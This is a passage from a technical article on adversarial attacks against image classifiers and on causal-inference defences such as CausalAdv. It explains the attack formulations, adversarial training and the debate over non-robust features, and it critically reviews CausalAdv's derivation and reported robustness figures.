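# Causal intervention as a defence against adversarial attacks on image classifiers

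## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and confounding

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier choose the wrong label, though a person usually doesn't notice the change. Researchers have proposed many explanations and defences. One family of defences uses causal inference, the part of statistics that distinguishes causation from correlation. Its proponents hold that classifiers are easy to attack because they learn signals that accompany a label without causing it. For instance, photographs of cows usually contain grass, so a network can learn to associate grass with the label "cow". They propose estimating what the classifier would predict without the link between such signals and the label, and training or building the network accordingly.

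CausalAdv, CONTA and CATT come up often in this literature, but only CausalAdv is a defence that its inventors tested against attacks. CONTA comes from image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), and CATT comes from tasks that combine images with language, such as captioning.

### Attacks within a budget

A classifier, for present purposes, is a neural network with parameters θ that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation under a constraint:

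$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. A common budget for this norm is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Some attacks instead use the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, or L0, the number of changed pixels. An adversarial example is an image x + δ, with δ within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on the same images under a stated attack.

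Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so every attack only approximates it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower the measured value.

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from an argument about linear models. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. With thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. For a deep network, FGSM takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

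$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such step with a large budget (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α. After each step it moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it, an operation written Π:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

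PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced the C&W attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, rather than the most damaging one of a given size. In the notation of *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), the attacker minimises the distance D(x, x + δ) on condition that the classifier returns a chosen class t and every pixel stays in its valid range. D can be any of the three norms above.

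*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD, FAB looks for a smallest perturbation, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 models.

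The set includes a gradient-free attack because a defence can look strong by hiding useful gradients from the attacker even though adversarial examples remain, a problem called gradient masking. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, is a standard example. Existing attacks failed against the second network, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this to the softmax, the final operation that turns raw scores into probabilities. Distillation made the raw scores so large that the softmax's gradient was close to zero. They modified a standard attack to scale the scores down, made two other minor changes, and got the network to assign the class they wanted to 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

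Their attack was adaptive, meaning that it was designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Other signs of a weak evaluation are easier to check. Networks trained on FGSM examples resisted attackers with full access to the network better than attackers without it, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes to gradient masking. Full access can only help an attacker, so such a result means the full-access attack was weak. Adaptive attacks have broken many later defences, and defences derived from causal reasoning need to be tested against them too.

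### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples made afresh as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave FGSM examples half the weight in the loss and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and stated the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

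The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it produces. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. In 2017 this gave 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet50, a common image network, in this way and measured 61.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. They attacked it with 100 steps of PGD towards one fixed wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack free to reach any wrong class. Clean accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 94.1% after ordinary training.

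TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, makes that price adjustable. It reads

$$\ell_{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f_θ(x) is the vector of class probabilities. The cross-entropy term ℓ_CE rewards the right answer on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities move when the attacker adds δ; the true label does not enter into it. A larger β buys consistency under attack at the expense of clean accuracy. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used TRADES with β = 5 on five sets of medical images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 the resulting networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, where ordinary networks fell to practically zero. On one of the sets, PathMNIST (tissue slides), clean accuracy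 dropped from 88.55% to 76.08%.

Neither loss contains any idea of *which* signals the network should stop using. That is the gap the causal methods propose to fill.

### Confounding, and what do(X=x) means

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect, with no loops. For photographs of animals, let C be the location, X what the photograph shows, and Y the label. A pasture puts grass in the picture, so there is an arrow C → X. Cows are more common in pastures than on beaches, so there is also an arrow C → Y. C is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks*, illustrate the harm with a classifier that has learned from sheep on grassland and fails on a sheep in the snow.

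As an invented example, let X = x mean "the lower half of the photograph is green". Half the photographs come from pastures and half from beaches. Green appears in 90% of the pasture photographs and 10% of the beach ones. Cows appear in 60% of the pasture photographs and 5% of the beach ones, whether or not the lower half is green. The probability of a cow is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 54.5% when we observe green and 10.5% when we do not. Green strongly predicts cows even though it has no effect on whether one is present.

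The notation do(X=x) expresses the difference. It means setting X to x from outside, say by painting the lower half green, as opposed to observing that it is green. Setting X cuts the arrow from C into X, because the place no longer decides the colour. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, write the two probabilities one under the other:

$$P(Y|X=x) = \sum_c P(Y|x,c)\,P(c|x)$$

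$$P(Y|do(X=x)) = \sum_c P(Y|x,c)\,P(c)$$

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The formula for observation weights each place by how common it is among green photographs, while the formula for intervention uses how common it is overall. With the numbers above, the second formula gives 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 32.5% both with and without green, so the correlation is gone. This second formula is called back-door adjustment because the route X ← C → Y enters X through an arrow pointing at it.

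A mediator is a variable that carries the effect of X to Y, as in X → M → Y. A classifier's internal features are often mediators, since the image determines the features and the features determine the predicted label. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect one wants to measure. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Fixing a collider's value can make its independent causes dependent, whereas fixing a confounder's value removes the dependence it creates. An image is a collider of its content (the factors that determine the label) and its style (everything else). For example, a brown blur in a photograph could be a cow or a heap of soil. Even if cows and soil heaps are unrelated in the world, ruling out the soil makes the cow more likely given this blur.

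Back-door adjustment requires knowing what the confounder C is and having a value for it. Image datasets seldom record confounders, and Liu and colleagues note that biases in visual data are complex and hard to tell apart. Most of the methods differ in how they address this problem. Some estimate a proxy for C from the image. CATT uses front-door adjustment, which works through an observed mediator when the confounder is hidden. CiiV uses an instrumental variable, which is independent of the confounder and affects Y only through X.

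"Causal intervention" also refers to a different technique, which removes a network's filters one at a time and detects attacked images by the change in predicted probability. The best-known example, *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), requires no retraining. Despite its similar name, CausalAdv is a different method that trains a network to resist attacks.

### Do attackers exploit signals that do not cause the label?

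All the causal defences rest on the hypothesis that attackers exploit signals which predict the label but do not cause it. The example of the cow on the grass does not establish this, because grass is large and visible, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot add any to an image. The hypothesis requires signals that predict labels as grass predicts cows, but that change under a perturbation too small to see.

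Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that such signals exist. They defined a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and took the label y to be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label (E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ). It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive under the worst perturbation in the budget (E[inf_δ y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some positive γ). A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

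In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary network and picked a target class t for each training image. They perturbed the image slightly until the network classified it as t, then relabelled it as t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on only these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set. If the perturbations were just noise that happened to fool one particular network, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

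The classifier learned a good deal when Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part seven years later and got similar figures, though they were lower where the relabelling followed a fixed rule.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
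|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, target class random | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The result in the last row counters an objection that Gabriel Goh raised in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). With random targets, the perturbation might add a trace of robust, visible features of the target class that the new network could learn from. When the target depends on the true class (every dog is assigned the target "cat", for example), the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the real test set, but the new network still did much better than chance.

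The result also holds for medical images. Mouton and colleagues ran the random-target version on their five medical datasets, and accuracy was well above chance on all of them. On PathMNIST, for example, it was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

The experiment shows that some signals are predictive and fragile. It does not show that they don't *cause* the label, which the causal literature often assumes without comment. There is a decent argument for that assumption. People assigned the labels, and a pattern that people cannot see cannot have influenced them, so its correlation with the label must have another source. Later work supports treating these signals as shortcuts. In the medical study, networks that relied mainly on robust features lost accuracy on ordinary test images but did far better on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded ones (45.78% against 24.89% on PathMNIST). Li,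 Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested non-robust features outside supervised learning. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one image without using labels, CIFAR-10 images carrying only non-robust features gave 43% of the accuracy of full images, while images carrying only robust features gave 79%. Li and colleagues meant this as a criticism of the claim that non-robust features are real properties of the data, but proponents of causal defences can also use it to support their view. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts" in the prevailing view, and reports that they can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered images.

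Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Whiskers are surely part of why someone calls a picture a cat. If they are right, a defence that removes all non-robust features also removes some of the causal signal, which might explain part of robust networks' loss of accuracy on clean images.

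Not every attack uses predictive signals, as Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many do not. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points and checked whether a successful perturbation also shifted the average output of those four. If the shift was less than a tenth of the typical distance between clean images of the two classes, they attributed the success to a quirk of the one network, which they called an "adversarial bug". A new network learned nothing from images that had been given perturbations designed to be bugs and relabelled as the target class. Its accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. On an ordinary network, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 fell below the threshold, and only 0.2% at 8/255, but on an adversarially trained network the share at 8/255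 was still 36.6%. The threshold is a matter of choice, and Crawford and colleagues say there is probably no sharp line between bugs and attacks that use predictive signals. The 36.6% figure still matters for causal defences that start from adversarial training, because a quirk that predicts nothing in the data gives them no spurious correlation to remove.

A second experiment from 2019 has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set from which they removed, as far as they could, every feature that network did not use. Ordinary training on this "robust" set gave a partly robust classifier, which suggested that cleaning the data might be enough. Crawford and colleagues found that such a classifier keeps 42.2% robust accuracy for perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% for 8/255, where adversarial training keeps 61.6%. Li and colleagues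 also found little robustness under AutoAttack. According to Crawford and colleagues, the new network learns non-robust features again from the cleaned images, because what counts as a feature depends on the network as well as the data. A causal method that filters its inputs and then trains in the ordinary way would probably have the same problem.

Some explanations of adversarial vulnerability, such as the linear argument behind FGSM, do not require spurious correlations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), who see no consensus on the mechanism, propose superposition as another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features that overlap slightly with a target feature, and the nudges add up. In small artificial networks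 that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. If this is the main mechanism in real classifiers, the vulnerability comes from how the network stores what it has learned, and removing confounders from the training signal would not obviously help. However, Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network. They could show only that adversarially trained versions of a ResNet18 appear to have less superposition by an indirect measure.

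## CausalAdv: aligning label and style statistics under attack

CausalAdv adds one term to the loss used in adversarial training. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) derived the term from a causal graph of how attacked images arise, and their paper was published at the ICLR conference in 2022 as *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*. The term trains a second classifier to predict the label from the features the main classifier leaves unused. On standard datasets of small photographs, CausalAdv raised robust accuracy by roughly 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

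### The graph, and attacks as soft interventions

The graph starts from the division of an image's causes into content C and style S. Content alone causes the label Y, and content and style together cause the image X. An attacker then looks at the image, the label and the network's weights θ and computes a perturbation E, which turns X into the attacked image X̃:

$$C \to Y,\qquad C \to X \leftarrow S,\qquad (X, Y, \theta) \to E,\qquad (X, E) \to \tilde X$$

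Zhang and colleagues drew the graph from background knowledge, because learning one from pixels is hard. They also assumed that content and style are independent. Removing the arrow θ → E from the graph gives a black-box attack, in which the attacker does not know the weights, while removing X → E gives an attack in which a single perturbation has to work on every image.

They write the perturbation as the output of a mechanism M, with U_E standing for anything random, such as PGD's random starting point:

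$$E := \mathcal{M}(X, Y, \theta, U_E)$$

An intervention on E can be hard or soft. A hard intervention fixes E's value. For example, do(E=0) leaves the images unchanged and gives the ordinary data distribution P(X, Y). A soft intervention replaces the mechanism M but keeps the arrows into E. An attack is a soft intervention whose new mechanism searches within the budget for the perturbation with the highest loss, as PGD does. Zhang and colleagues call the result the adversarial distribution, P_θ(X̃, Y), where θ denotes the weights the attacker targeted.

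So far this only restates the inner maximum of adversarial training in causal notation. The theory's substantive claim is about style and label.

### Why style can predict the label once the image is known

In this graph, style and label are independent across the whole dataset, since neither causes the other and they have no common cause. But content and style both cause the image, which makes it a collider, so conditioning on the image makes style and label dependent along the path S → X ← C → Y.

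Suppose that content and style are two fair coins, each 0 or 1, that the label equals the content, and that the image shows only the sum of content and style. Over all images, knowing the style does not help predict the label. But if an image shows 1, exactly one of the coins is 1, so the label must be the opposite of the style.

Zhang and colleagues argue that networks learn this conditional association because it holds in the training images and in ordinary test images, and that attackers break it. They expand the label's probability over styles, once for ordinary images and once for attacked ones:

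$$P(Y|X) = \sum_s P(s|X)\,P(Y|X,s)$$

$$P_\theta(Y|\tilde X) = \sum_s P_\theta(s|\tilde X)\,P_\theta(Y|\tilde X,s)$$

An attack could change either factor. A perturbation within the budget can hardly change the style, such as the texture of an object, so the paper attributes the attack's effect to the second factor. The attacker chooses the perturbation E after seeing the label. The same pixels and style can therefore go with a different label in attacked images than in ordinary photographs.

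The argument has two weak points. First, Zhang and colleagues say that it explains the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, but those features correlate with the label across the whole dataset, whereas S does not. The example of the cow on the grass doesn't fit either, because the graph makes content and style independent. A feature computed from the image can correlate with the label, but only because the image also carries content.

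Second, the dependence disappears when the image determines the label. In the coin example, a sum of 0 or 2 determines the content, so the style adds no information about it. People can label most photographs in these datasets with little doubt, and a change of 8/255 per pixel rarely makes them less sure. The argument works better for a network's internal features than for the image, because the features lose some of the image's information and may leave the content ambiguous.

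### From the alignment objective to a loss

If the attack works by changing the association between label and style, a natural remedy is to make that association the same with and without an attack. Zhang and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P(Y|X),\,P_\theta(Y|\tilde X)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y|X,s),\,P_\theta(Y|\tilde X,s)\big)$$

where d measures the distance between two distributions and λ sets the weight of the style part.

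Nobody can write down the adversarial distribution, so CausalAdv replaces each distance with something a network can compute. It takes d to be the total variation distance and uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between two distributions by the sum of their distances from the classifier's output distribution. This requires comparing the distributions at the same pixel values, so CausalAdv assumes that clean and attacked images range over the same set. Pinsker's inequality then bounds each distance in the sum by the square root of half a Kullback–Leibler divergence. CausalAdv drops the square roots, which leaves divergences that training can reduce by minimising cross-entropy (CE).

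The first part of the objective becomes ordinary classification of attacked and clean images by the main classifier h. The second part needs another classifier, g, which predicts the label from style features s(X). The full loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(X+E_{adv}),Y\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(X),Y\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(s(X+E_{adv})),Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(s(X)),Y\big)\Big]$$

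with β set to 1 in all the experiments. The two classifiers share every layer except the last. That sharing is how g affects h: training changes the common features so that g, too, gets the label right on clean and attacked images.

CausalAdv therefore keeps the link between style and label, training the style features to predict the label and to keep predicting it under attack. Debbi observes that Zhang and colleagues do not address the elimination of spurious correlations, which they list as future work. The method fits oddly with their diagnosis that networks rely too much on such correlations. One justification is that an attacker gains nothing from an association that stays the same under attack.

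With λ = 0 and γ = 0, only the first term remains, which is Mądry's adversarial training. CausalAdv-M keeps γ = 0 and adds the style term. CausalAdv-T also replaces the true label in the first term with the network's prediction on the clean image, h(X). The stated reason for this replacement is that networks in adversarial training often have too little capacity and soft targets are easier to fit, which has nothing to do with causation. Without the style term, CausalAdv-T is the same as TRADES with a consistency weight of 1/γ, except for an entropy term. Comparing CausalAdv-M with Mądry's method, and CausalAdv-T with TRADES, therefore shows what the style term adds.

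### The style features and the bound

The loss still contains an average over styles that nobody has observed. Zhang and colleagues assume that the style features of an image follow a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ(X) computed from the image and the same variance σ² in every direction. They could estimate the average by drawing noise many times, but for a linear g there is a shortcut. Let W_j be g's weight vector for class j. The loss on an image with true class y and style features ŝ is

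$$\log \sum_j e^{(W_j - W_y)^\top \hat s}$$

The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of the exponential of a Gaussian has a simple formula. Together these give an upper bound on the average loss. The bound is the ordinary cross-entropy of an adjusted probability for the true class:

$$\bar P(Y=y) = \frac{e^{W_y^\top \mu}}{\sum_j e^{W_j^\top \mu \,+\, \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_j - W_y\|^2}}$$

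Only the mean and the variance appear in it, so training needs no sampling.

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other's. Without noise, the correct class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. Now let σ = 1, and let the squared distance between the two weight vectors be 2. The bound adds ½ × 1 × 2 = 1 to the wrong class's logit, which reduces the margin to 1 and the probability to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313. Averaging over the noise exactly would give a loss of about 0.24, so the bound is somewhat pessimistic. Under the bound, a probability of 0.881 requires a margin of 3 instead of 2, and this extra margin grows with the noise and the distance between the weight vectors.

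The remaining unknown is the mean μ(X). Call the network's last layer of features r. The main classifier multiplies r by a weight matrix W_c to get its logits, and Zhang and colleagues treat these logits as the content. They set the mean of the style features to W_s r and choose W_s so that

$$W_s M W_c^\top = 0$$

where M is the covariance matrix of r. This makes content and style uncorrelated. If r is Gaussian, they are also independent, as the graph requires. ResNet-18 ends in 512 features and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the logits depend on at most ten directions in feature space, and the style features come from the roughly 500 that are left.

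The construction defines content as whatever the label layer currently uses, so if that layer relies on a fragile texture, the texture counts as content. The Gaussian assumption is also only approximate, since ResNet-18's final features are averages of non-negative numbers. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, cite a 2019 proof that fully unsupervised learning cannot separate the factors behind a dataset. CausalAdv has no style labels, so any separation of style from content has to come from the choice of architecture and loss.

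### Neither back-door nor front-door adjustment

CausalAdv does not estimate P(Y|do(X)), which would be useless for classification under its own causal graph. In that graph, content is the confounder because it causes both the image and the label, and no arrow runs from the image to the label. Changing the image therefore does not change the label, just as repainting a photograph of a dog does not change which animal was photographed, so P(Y|do(X=x)) equals P(Y). A classifier that computed this quantity would output the overall class frequencies for every image.

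The expansion over styles looks like back-door adjustment, but it weights each style by P(s|X) instead of P(s). With these weights, the sum is just the law of total probability, which holds for any variable, causal or not. Front-door adjustment would need a mediator between image and label, and the graph has none. The only interventions are on E, and these are the attacks themselves.

Ness and colleagues describe the Gaussian noise on the style features as an approximation to back-door adjustment. But the noise is centred on the image's own estimated style, so it covers styles close to that one, whereas back-door adjustment would draw from the styles of the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to adjust for a confounder. They contrast their work with CiiV, which they say relies on "a strong assumption that the adversarial vulnerability results from the confounding effect".

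### Measured robustness

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They made the training examples with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 and trained for 120 epochs (passes through the data). For each method they report results for two checkpoints (saved copies of the network), the most robust one and the last one. The figures below are percentage accuracies for the most robust checkpoints, with 20-step attacks.

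| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 C&W | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 83.56 | 51.92 | 51.00 | 55.98 | 25.15 | 24.04 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 52.51 | 54.07 | 27.62 | 25.44 |
| TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 51.39 | 53.85 | 27.91 | 24.09 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 52.95 | 53.17 | 28.57 | 25.74 |

The style term raises the accuracy of Mądry's method under PGD-20 by about 2.5 points on both datasets, but lowers its clean accuracy by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Adding the term to TRADES raises PGD-20 accuracy by less (0.9 and 0.7 points) and lowers clean accuracy by less. The standard deviations for PGD-20 are between 0.13 and 0.18 points, so noise between runs is unlikely to explain these differences.

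The best evidence comes from AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues ran on a larger network, WRN-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10. CausalAdv raised robust accuracy from 49.58% to 51.56% when added to Mądry's method (CausalAdv-M) and from 52.46% to 54.09% when added to TRADES. A competing method from 2020, which normalises features and weights, reached 53.74%. CausalAdv's gains are larger here than under PGD-20 on the same network (1.5 and 0.7 points), which makes it unlikely that the style term merely hinders PGD. But plain TRADES still beats CausalAdv-M, so on this network the consistency term of TRADES adds more robustness than the causal term.

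On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the gains under 40-step PGD were only 0.6 and 0.2 points. Debbi suspects the method is poorly suited to such data because handwritten digits have little style to model. But the baselines were already near 96%, which left little room for improvement. He also objects that Zhang and colleagues did not test on larger and more complex data such as ImageNet.

The headline figures depend on a good choice of λ. Zhang and colleagues tried five values from 0.2 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and describe both variants as relatively insensitive to it. CausalAdv-M reaches the 54.44% in the table at λ = 1, the value they used, and between 53.16% and 53.65% at the other four. All of these beat Mądry's 51.92%, but the typical gain is about 1.5 points. CausalAdv-T at λ = 2 does worse than TRADES on both clean accuracy (74.42%) and accuracy under PGD-20 (52.07%). With a small λ it beats TRADES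 on both, reaching 81.72% clean and 54.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.2. The equivalent gains on CIFAR-100 are 0.06 points in clean accuracy and 0.20 in robust accuracy, which are too small to mean much.

### Checks against gradient masking

Zhang and colleagues also checked the last CIFAR-10 checkpoint of CausalAdv-M for gradient masking. Accuracy was 59.17% under single-step FGSM and, as expected, lower under the stronger PGD-20, at 51.82%. Under black-box PGD it was 83.65%, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 83.72%. They count the black-box result in the method's favour, because full access should help an attacker, but an attack that fooled the network on so few images could not have exposed gradient masking.

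The adaptive attack in CausalAdv is not very demanding either. It runs PGD on the full training loss, including the style term, and accuracy went from 51.82% to 51.68%. The prediction comes from h alone, so an attacker who also tries to raise g's loss uses part of the budget on a classifier that doesn't affect the result. This attack was therefore unlikely to do much better than ordinary PGD.

Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered CausalAdv-M's accuracy by 3.8 points, to 48.05%. As a rough comparison, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) reports a drop of 1.9 points, from 46.62% to 44.72%, for a plain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose robust accuracy implies adversarial training. CausalAdv-M lost twice as much, which suggests that PGD-20 overstates its robustness. Zhang and colleagues do not report PGD-100 for their baselines. If their Mądry network, at 46.38%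 for the last checkpoint, also lost 1.9 points, CausalAdv-M's lead would shrink from 5.4 points to about 3.6. Stopping the attack early therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent gain, but not most of it.

The lead is much larger at the last checkpoint than at the best one because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall during adversarial training while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues say that their method drastically reduces this overfitting, and compare a robust accuracy of 54.44% at the best checkpoint with 50.93% at the last. But in their results table, the first figure is for the PGD-20 attack and the second is for C&W. Under PGD-20, accuracy at the last checkpoint is 51.82%, so the true fall is 2.6 points, less than the 3.5 points their comparison implies.

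The claim itself holds only in some settings. The falls in PGD-20 accuracy from the best to the last checkpoint, in percentage points, are:

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 5.54 | 3.52 | 4.42 |
| CausalAdv-M | 2.62 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| TRADES | 0.84 | 1.11 | 4.65 |
| CausalAdv-T | 0.91 | 0.06 | 2.21 |

The style term halves the fall for Mądry's method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but increases it on CIFAR-100. For TRADES, the term clearly helps on the larger network but makes no real difference with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

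### Is the gain due to the causal idea?

The style term might help for reasons unrelated to style. It adds a second classifier on the shared features, trains it on attacked images and requires a larger margin from it. Any of these could act as ordinary regularisation (a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely). Zhang and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, only switches whole terms of the loss on and off, so it shows that the style term helps but not why. The CIFAR-100 columns in the ablation table also repeat the CIFAR-10 figures, presumably by mistake.

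A more telling test would keep the second classifier but remove the causal part. For instance, g could predict the label from all the features, or from a random projection of them, instead of from the complement of the content weights. If robust accuracy rose just as much, the split into content and style would not be the cause of the gain. The ablations do not include such a test, nor do they set σ to zero, which would show whether the noise matters.

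Two experiments in the paper's appendices come closer to testing the causal explanation, and neither supports it. The bound holds for a linear g, but the main results use a small neural network. With a linear g, CausalAdv-M reaches 53.36% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, about a point less. Keeping the square roots from Pinsker's inequality, as the derivation requires, lowers accuracy to 52.98%. Both changes follow the theory more closely, and both shrink the gain over Mądry's 51.92%, to 1.4 and 1.1 points respectively. CausalAdv-T's accuracy also falls, but only slightly (from 54.55% to 54.31% and 54.12%). This doesn't refute the causal account, but much of CausalAdv-M's advantage seems to come from choices that the account doesn't explain.

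They also sorted test images into ten groups by how far an attack moved the predicted probabilities, and found CausalAdv-M more robust than Mądry's method where the shift was large. They take this as support for their theory, because a large shift means a large difference between the natural and adversarial distributions. But an ordinary defence also fails most often on those images, so almost any better defence would gain the most there.

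A related doubt arose about CAMA, which models perturbations as a separate cause of the image and which Zhang and colleagues regard as their closest predecessor. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) introduced CAMA, and the published NeurIPS meta-review called the paper's causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and said that essentially all the causal notions could be removed. This criticism applies less to CausalAdv, because its causal graph led to a new term that helps. But one could also describe that term without causal language, as an auxiliary classifier on the unused features.

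In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review earlier defences, including TRADES, but do not mention CausalAdv, although their own method is also a causal form of adversarial training. Ness and colleagues rebuilt four causal networks (CausalAdv, CAMA, CaaM and DICE) on the same ResNet-18 and tested them on three datasets against seven attacks with full access to the weights. They also measured how well each network decorrelates its causal signal from its confounder signal, which in CausalAdv are the content and style features. Networks that did this better were also more robust, with a correlation of 0.82.

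This correlation is the best independent support for separating content from style, but it rests on only twelve points, from four models on three datasets. It may also be confounded by adversarial training, which Ness and colleagues say CausalAdv and DICE use, while CAMA trains on shifted images and CaaM was designed to recognise objects in unusual settings. Adversarial training makes a network more robust whether or not it separates anything. If it also decorrelates the two signals, the correlation would appear even if the separation contributed nothing.

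## Image background as the confounder: CONTA, DHAT and HICAT

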